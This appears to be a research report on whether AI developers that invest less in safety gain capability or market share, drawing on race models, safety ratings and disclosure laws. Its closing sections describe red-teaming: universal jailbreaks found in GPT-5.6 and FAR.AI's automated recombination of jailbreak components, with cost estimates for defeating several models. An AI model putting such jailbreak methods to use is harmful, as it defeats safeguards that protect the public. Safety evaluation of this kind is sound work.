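# Do Less Cautious AI Developers Lead the Frontier? The Evidence from 2023 to 2026

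## The claim and the developers it is about

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing chips, and most of them release a new model every few months. Before releasing a model, they decide how thoroughly to check it for dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These checks take time and money, so many arguments about an AI race assume that a company that checks less thoroughly will pull ahead.

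The claim is that developers who put less effort into safety gain capability or market position as a result. In this report, caution means the effort a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to find and reduce a model's dangers before and after release. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date.

The words "because of it" make this a claim about cause, which a ranking of companies cannot settle. A cautious company might lead a careless one because it owns more chips, even if safety work would slow either of them down.

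### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat the claim often mean different things by it. In the capability version, less caution makes a developer's models better, because the chips, staff and weeks that would have gone into safety go into training instead. In the market version, a less cautious company can win customers and money with a model no more capable than its rivals', by launching a month sooner, charging less, or letting the model answer requests that others refuse. The much weaker no-penalty version is that less caution doesn't harm capability or sales.

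Evidence for one version of the claim may not support the others. Suppose a company releases a strong model without publishing any safety tests, and its sales hold up. That supports the no-penalty version. But it is very little evidence for the capability version, which requires that the same company, with the same chips and staff, would have built a weaker model if it had tested more. The capability version could also be true and the market version false, if skipping tests gave a company a better model that banks and hospitals declined to buy.

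### Why it matters whether the claim is true

If the capability or the market version holds, competition favors carelessness. Companies that skip precautions attract money, which pays for their next and larger models, and cautious rivals either copy them or fall behind. This can happen even if nobody involved wants a dangerous result. Under the no-penalty version the pressure is milder. Caution neither hurts nor helps a company, so precautions depend on the convictions of managers or on the law.

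Companies can also change what they do because they believe the claim. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, once promised to stop training a model that crossed certain danger thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic explains its reasoning more fully in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it based the change on a forecast.

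The forecast concerns a full pause, which would set a company back far more than ordinary testing does, so one can accept it and still doubt that everyday safety work makes any company lose the lead. Anthropic's experience so far supports that doubt. When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had on its own installed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but doubted that this would remain true for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that the company lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections where these work better at a similar cost.

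A clause in Anthropic's current policy makes it harder to infer cause and effect from the record. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the lead produces the caution in this case, a study that found cautious companies in front could be detecting only this effect.

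The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi recorded a reaction common among close observers, who asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Belief in the claim can therefore spread from company to company, whether or not anyone has checked it.

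### From training to release

A model begins as an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text, computer code and images, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions or repair software. The developer does this using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

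Caution can have drawbacks in both pretraining and post-training. A developer may remove dangerous material, such as detailed virology, from the pretraining data and lose some useful biology too. In post-training, the developer may teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which uses chips and staff time and can make the model refuse harmless requests as well.

Next the developer tests the finished model for dangerous capabilities. Its own staff, and sometimes outside specialists, act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the model, which is known as red-teaming. The main burden is the time this takes, especially if the testers find a problem that the developer has to fix. By then the company has often begun using the model internally to write code and do research. This weakens one step in the claim, because delaying a model's sale doesn't necessarily delay the research it speeds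 up. Launch delays therefore matter most directly to the market version of the claim.

Before release, the developer also installs safeguards, measures that stop a released model from causing or assisting harm. Refusal training is one, and others work outside the model. Anthropic lists filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous material, access controls that exempt trusted users from the filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Filters use computing power for every request they check, and they sometimes block a paying customer's legitimate question. Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

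The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through most of these steps in the summer of 2026. OpenAI first released the model only to selected partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. Within hours, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across a whole class of requests, in this case cyberattacks. OpenAI said it dealt with them before the public launch on July 9, about two weeks after it had announced its work with the government. Because the government requested the restricted release, it is debatable how much of those two weeks to count as OpenAI's own caution.

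Developers release models in one of two forms. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The filters on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies, users can train the refusals away, and no one can recall the copies. Most of the caution that matters for open-weight models therefore has to come before release, or consist in not releasing them.

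### The documents and the companies

Outsiders see little of this work directly, so they rely on what developers publish. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy, applied across a developer's models, that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

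System cards and safety frameworks became customary after 2023. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March of that year, and Anthropic issued its first safety framework in September. The framework was built on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a given level of capability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top", in which companies feel pressure to strengthen their safeguards. The claim predicts the reverse. The spread of frameworks suggests that rivals will copy caution as well as carelessness, although a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by holding back a product.

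Most of the evidence on the claim comes from ten developers. In the table, "technical reports" are papers that describe how a developer built and trained a model and how the model scored on standard tests. Safety is usually a minor topic in them. The entries on safety frameworks are based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence, which runs to June 3, 2026 and does not cover Moonshot.

| Developer (main models) | Country | Weights | Usual safety documentation |
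|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | US | Closed | Safety framework, system cards, periodic Risk Reports |
| OpenAI (GPT) | US | Mostly closed | Safety framework, system cards |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | UK and US | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open | Safety framework, model cards |
| Meta (Llama, Muse) | US | Llama open, Muse Spark closed | Safety framework, reports on some models |
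| xAI (Grok) | US | Mostly closed | Safety framework, system cards for some releases only |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | China | Open | Technical reports, no safety framework |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Many open, largest models closed | Technical reports, no safety framework |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | China | Open | Technical reports |
| Z.ai (GLM) | China | Mostly open | Technical reports, no safety framework |
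| Mistral (Mistral) | France | Some open, some closed | Technical reports, no full safety framework |

xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since 2026, and some writers now call it SpaceXAI. The change of ownership has legal consequences: Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November over sexualized images that people had made with Grok, as reported by Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

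Every developer with a published framework is American or, in Google DeepMind's case, belongs to an American company. This makes the claim harder to test, because American companies also have easier access to the best chips, which affect capability whatever a company does about safety. Developers without a published framework may still take precautions. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiatives, so some of their precautions may be responses to rules that foreign readers don't see applied.

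### Laws that require disclosure

Until 2025 these publications were voluntary almost everywhere. California made them mandatory for some developers with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and in effect from the start of 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original run and later adjustments. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties if they and their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card.

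The threshold is based on computing power, so the law does not cover a developer that reaches high capability while staying below it. That could matter for companies that aim to train their models cheaply.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what goes in its framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to place each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and it did assess both models under an older internal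 framework. The Midas Project has also argued that xAI may have broken the law by launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety.

These disputes show that companies have an incentive to make vague promises, because detailed ones are easier to break and breaking them can lead to a penalty. The penalties are small, however. Forlini puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

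New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. All three states let companies design their own precautions and give public bodies the means to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach. Illinois goes further and is the first American state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, as the Center for AI Safety reported.

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models, and must publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice,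 whose safety chapter applies only to them, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another method.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission says it can demand access to a model, order the model off the market, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. The answers go to the regulator, so anyone else comparing how cautious these companies are still has to rely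 mainly on what the companies publish voluntarily or under California law.

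## What formal models of AI races predict

The claim that less cautious developers lead usually rests on reasoning about incentives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, asserts that disregarding safety makes it "faster and easier" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It cites an unpublished 2022 paper for this. Economists and game theorists have put similar reasoning into equations, and in most of their models the least cautious developer doesn't end up in front.

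### The informal argument

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks the reasoning into four premises:

1. Cautious developers build more slowly than careless ones, because tests use chips and time, and a failed test can mean retraining the model. Launch delays and the measured cost of safety work can confirm or refute this.
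2. Without laws, only cautious developers adopt new precautions, so safety research slows them further and leaves careless ones alone. Published policies and test reports show, at least roughly, who adopts what.
3. A lead compounds, because a better model attracts investment and helps to build its successor. If so, the gaps between developers should widen from year to year, which dated test scores can show.
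4. Careless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe. No record can settle this yet, but the claim about who leads doesn't depend on it.

The argument depends on the premise that caution slows a developer down, which the post calls "perhaps the weakest". The post also grants that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different safety practices, but expects this to change. Their capabilities may stay similar if tests take little time or money, if business customers choose a safer supplier for fear of leaked data, or if a careless company suffers a failure that sets it back further than the tests would have.

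The argument doesn't specify how much caution slows a developer down, if at all. A company that is far enough ahead can move more slowly than its rivals and still finish first.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

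Suppose a cautious team has capability 0.6 and safety 0.5, while a careless team has capability 0.4 and safety 0.1. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.1 and 0.3, so the careless team wins despite being less capable, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the cautious team's capability rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, it wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster drops to 50%.

In general, the cautious team wins if its lead in capability is larger than the extra safety it has chosen. Its extra safety was 0.4 in both races, so it lost the first, where its lead was 0.2, and won the second, where its lead was 0.5.

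Armstrong and colleagues assume that each added unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. For real companies the ratio is unknown, and it is easier to measure the tradeoff in time. A developer can spend six extra weeks on testing and still launch first if it is four months ahead, but not if it is three weeks ahead. If testing also delays the start of each new model by six weeks, the four-month lead is gone after three models. If research continues during the tests, most of the lead survives.

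### What happens when the teams choose

The example fixed the safety levels, but Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose them and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

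In the first case, every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has an advantage of Δ over the runner-up and picks safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently, if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e (or at 1, if Δ/e is larger than 1) and wins.

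With full enmity, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if its lead is 0.5, but only 0.2 if its lead is 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. In equilibrium, the team with capability 0.6 that lost the first race above would cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.2 and win.

This model is a standard reference for the idea that races erode safety, and it supports that idea because the threat of a careless rival makes the most capable team less careful. But the most capable team always wins in the model, so it does not support the claim that carelessness produces the leader.

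If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety. With two fully hostile teams, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with capability 0.6 picks 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.4 that picks 0.2. An outsider who saw the more cautious team win might conclude that caution had helped, although it lowered the team's score. If teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level and the most capable team wins.

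What teams know about their own and their rivals' capabilities also affects the risk. For two fully hostile teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 25% chance of disaster when the teams know nothing, 50% when each knows its own capability, and 52% when everything is public. By contrast, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information usually makes a race less risky than private information. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. In both papers, close races are the dangerous ones.

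### Leads that only improve the odds

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. In later models, victory is a matter of probability, which is more realistic. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the frontrunner's chance of winning depends on its lead divided by the uncertainty of the technology. If both sides pause, a lead equal to the uncertainty gives the frontrunner a 73% chance, and tripling the uncertainty cuts that to 58%. Under assumptions like these, a careless developer will sometimes overtake a stronger one by luck, so a single case is weak evidence that less cautious developers lead the frontier.

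Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replaced fixed capability with computing power that developers buy and divide between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In their illustrations, performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Suppose two developers own equal numbers of chips, and one devotes 20% of them to safety and the other 5%. The more cautious developer has a 48% chance of winning. It would draw level with 19% more chips, and with twice as many as its rival its chance would be 56%. A modest difference in chips can therefore offset the effect of a large difference in caution. This makes computing power an awkward confounder, a factor that affects both caution and capability and can make them look causally linked.

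Jensen and colleagues also include a parameter for the safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. A high value means that safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises. The value can be negative if customers buy only safe products. The paper's example is self-driving cars, a market in which a careless company would lose sales.

The effect of cheaper computing power depends on the size of the safety tax. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if, as spending on performance and safety grows in proportion, the added performance creates danger faster than the added safety work removes it. Otherwise it makes disaster less likely. Giving one developer a small price advantage can also reduce safety, but a very large advantage increases it, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can win while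 spending heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many settings but did not prove them in general. The last result matches the 2013 model, in which a big lead lets a developer be more cautious.

### More companies, and the size of the effect

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a fixed pool of resources is split among competing firms. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as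 well try to win. The same account describes an advantage of caution, which is that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much labs would slow down under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff. It models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

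Gan traces the difference to two causes. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and it counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

If only one lab cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. By Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

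In the same model, a near-total pause can be ruinous for a lab, but ordinary safety work sets it back very little. Each lab starts with 5% of its computing power devoted to safety. If one lab doubled that share by taking chips from research, the formulas imply a delay of a little over half a month and a fall in its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 32%.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of arriving early so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model cannot show that real labs face such a race, but it does show that the claim could be true of drastic restraint and practically false of testing.

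### When the leader waits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a common maximum. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises steadily, but more slowly than that maximum. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

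The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race beyond the threshold. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium but holding back still is.

The boundaries depend on three quantities: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it; and g, the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of the maximum. The middle range begins at a disaster rate of (1 − g)(α − β) and ends at (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, it runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, so firms hold back at lower levels of danger.

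When firms hold back, the one behind still develops at full speed. The leader stops at some distance above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level, they advance together, only as fast as the threshold rises. The careless firm catches up only because the leader waits, and it doesn't overtake. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait and keeps its lead.

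Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, firms keep cooperating only if the delay before others see the model is short enough.

Two other models lead to different conclusions about restraint. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rival states are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster won't slow a race at all, because a disaster caused by either side harms both equally and so doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying and waiting.

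Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about what a pause achieves. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so a pause protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader lowers the danger immediately, and the rival may respond by holding back too. Which assumption fits better depends on whether companies can see and respond to one another's moves.

### Who should lead, and how careful the leader should be

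The models make different predictions about the record.

| Source | Who should lead | The leader's caution as rivals draw near |
|---|---|---|
| Informal argument | The least cautious developer, by a growing margin | No clear prediction |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The most capable team | Falls in proportion to the lead, if capabilities are public |
| Jensen and colleagues | Most likely the developer with the most effective computing power | Falls if the safety tax is high, otherwise stays high |
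| Fudenberg and Koh, firms racing | Whichever firm started ahead | None at any distance |
| Fudenberg and Koh, firms holding back | The early leader, until the follower draws level | Continues, provided safety research is not too far behind |

The labs in Gan's model are identical, so none leads, and the number of rivals matters more than the distance between them. Each lab puts 11% of its computing power into research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

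In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other by choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The analysis included 338 participants. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied.

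Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, as the 2013 model would suggest. The evidence is weak, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis and the researchers hadn't planned to test it. A rival's last move predicted a player's choice much more reliably, and players tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

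Winners had made somewhat more unsafe choices than losers. This is expected, because both players start level and the rules let a careless player advance 50% faster. With no head start, any delay from caution is larger than the cautious player's lead, and this is the only situation in which all these approaches predict an advantage for the careless player.

Real developers start with different capabilities, so a cautious company in first place is equally consistent with the 2013 model, in which caution slows development, and with a world in which it doesn't. Changes over time are more informative. If the leader reduces its precautions whenever a rival closes in, caution probably does slow development, and the leader could be cautious only because it was ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay already allows for this, since it lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If the leader keeps its precautions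 as the gap narrows and still stays ahead, they probably slow development less than the claim requires.

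## How a developer's caution can be measured

An outsider needs a way to measure a leader's precautions to see whether it keeps them as rivals catch up. Researchers have used four kinds of evidence: what a developer publishes, what it does before release, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how much harm its models later cause. Only the work a developer does is caution itself, though people often treat all four as one thing. Publications, strong safeguards and a clean record are signs of that work, and a company can have any of them without the others.

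A developer's ranking for caution can depend on the measure used. OpenAI would rank near the top if judged by its documents but near the bottom if judged by the number of lawsuits against it. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published a detailed system card, had at least five outside organizations test the model, and offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for its biological safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that the company removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time.

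### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index combines all four kinds of evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for earlier editions.

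Seven experts on machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies, with each expert covering the domains that matched their expertise. They used written standards rather than a curve. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. Each expert decided how much to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so each domain counts for one sixth of the total however many indicators it contains.

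| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
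| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk Assessment comes closest to caution as defined here, because it covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, tests by outsiders, and rewards for finding flaws. The top three companies all have a C+ in it, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other domains. Going by the letter grades, more than a third of the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from Governance, which covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers. Governance doesn't measure testing, though good governance may well make a company more careful later.

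Lower in the ranking, the order depends on which domains the institute includes. xAI did slightly better than Z.ai and Alibaba in Risk Assessment, but it ranks below both because of its F in Current Harms, where the experts held it responsible for sexualized images that people had made with Grok. Judging by the letter grades, xAI would rank above both without that domain.

The ranking also shifts between editions. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth, Z.ai fifth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Some of xAI's fall may come from changes in measurement, since the institute had added two indicators to Current Harms, one for major incidents and one for military use. It also counts answering its survey as an indicator.

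The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. A gap as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba is not evidence that one company is more cautious than the other.

### What companies do before release

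The evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism at only three of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A year later Meta had joined them, with tests covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI reported some biology, chemistry and hacking benchmarks for Grok 4.1, but nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute found no tests for any of these dangers at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

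Even the leaders left large gaps. A human uplift trial compares people who attempt a dangerous task with a model's help to people who attempt it without. No company ran one on the model that the experts graded, though Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. No company had hired independent experts to check its safety evaluations, either.

Outside testers got little time before release, with the longest continuous access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind lasting between two and three weeks. OpenAI reported that outside tests ended only after its own staff were already using the model widely, whereas Meta finished outside tests before wide internal use. Meta named eight outside organizations that had worked on its model, Google DeepMind named three, and Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute. A ranking by the number of outside testers would therefore put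 Meta ahead of Anthropic, which leads the index as a whole. This number is a crude measure, since one team with deep access may find more problems than eight teams without it.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data and their policy on whistleblowers. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although the index had also made many of its criteria stricter. IBM came first with 95, but it estimates that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, so its score has little bearing on how developers handle the dangers of frontier models.

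Companies that are open about one subject can be secretive about another. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for disclosures about computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. On risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60%, while DeepSeek earned 20%, as did Google for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Google published the Gemini 2.5 model card very late. A year later, the AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for Risk Assessment and DeepSeek an F. Whether Google looks more like DeepSeek or Anthropic can therefore depend on the rating and the year.

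A company can raise its transparency score through paperwork alone. Wan and colleagues sent each company a draft of its results, and the companies' replies raised the average score by almost ten points. But only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found in interviews that developers often give low priority to disclosing information such as data and costs, unless disclosing it helps to sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

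SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' policies for managing risk. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index isn't fully independent of these ratings, since its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's list of indicators.

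An outsider can learn very little about a developer's caution from whether it has a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, including xAI.

System cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words. A long card is decent evidence that a company ran many tests, but it is no evidence that a bad result would have delayed the launch.

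### How well safeguards hold

Researchers can also test a model's safeguards by attacking them, instead of relying on the developer's word. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, compared four companies this way. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, wrote software that recombined these automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find one.

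FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area cost $58, and one that worked for hacking alone cost $24.

The table sets these results beside the other ratings, for the five developers that appear in at least three of them.

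| Developer | Safety grade, 2026 | Points for disclosing risks, 2025 | SaferAI's rating, 2025 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 60% | 35% | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 60% | 33% | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 20% | Under $300 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 20% | 22% | No result |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0% | 18% | $58 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank at the top and xAI at the bottom on all four measures. The measures rest on different evidence, so this agreement is probably not due to how caution was measured. Google DeepMind is harder to place because it belongs to the leading group in the AI Safety Index, but its safeguards were far closer in strength to xAI's than to Anthropic's.

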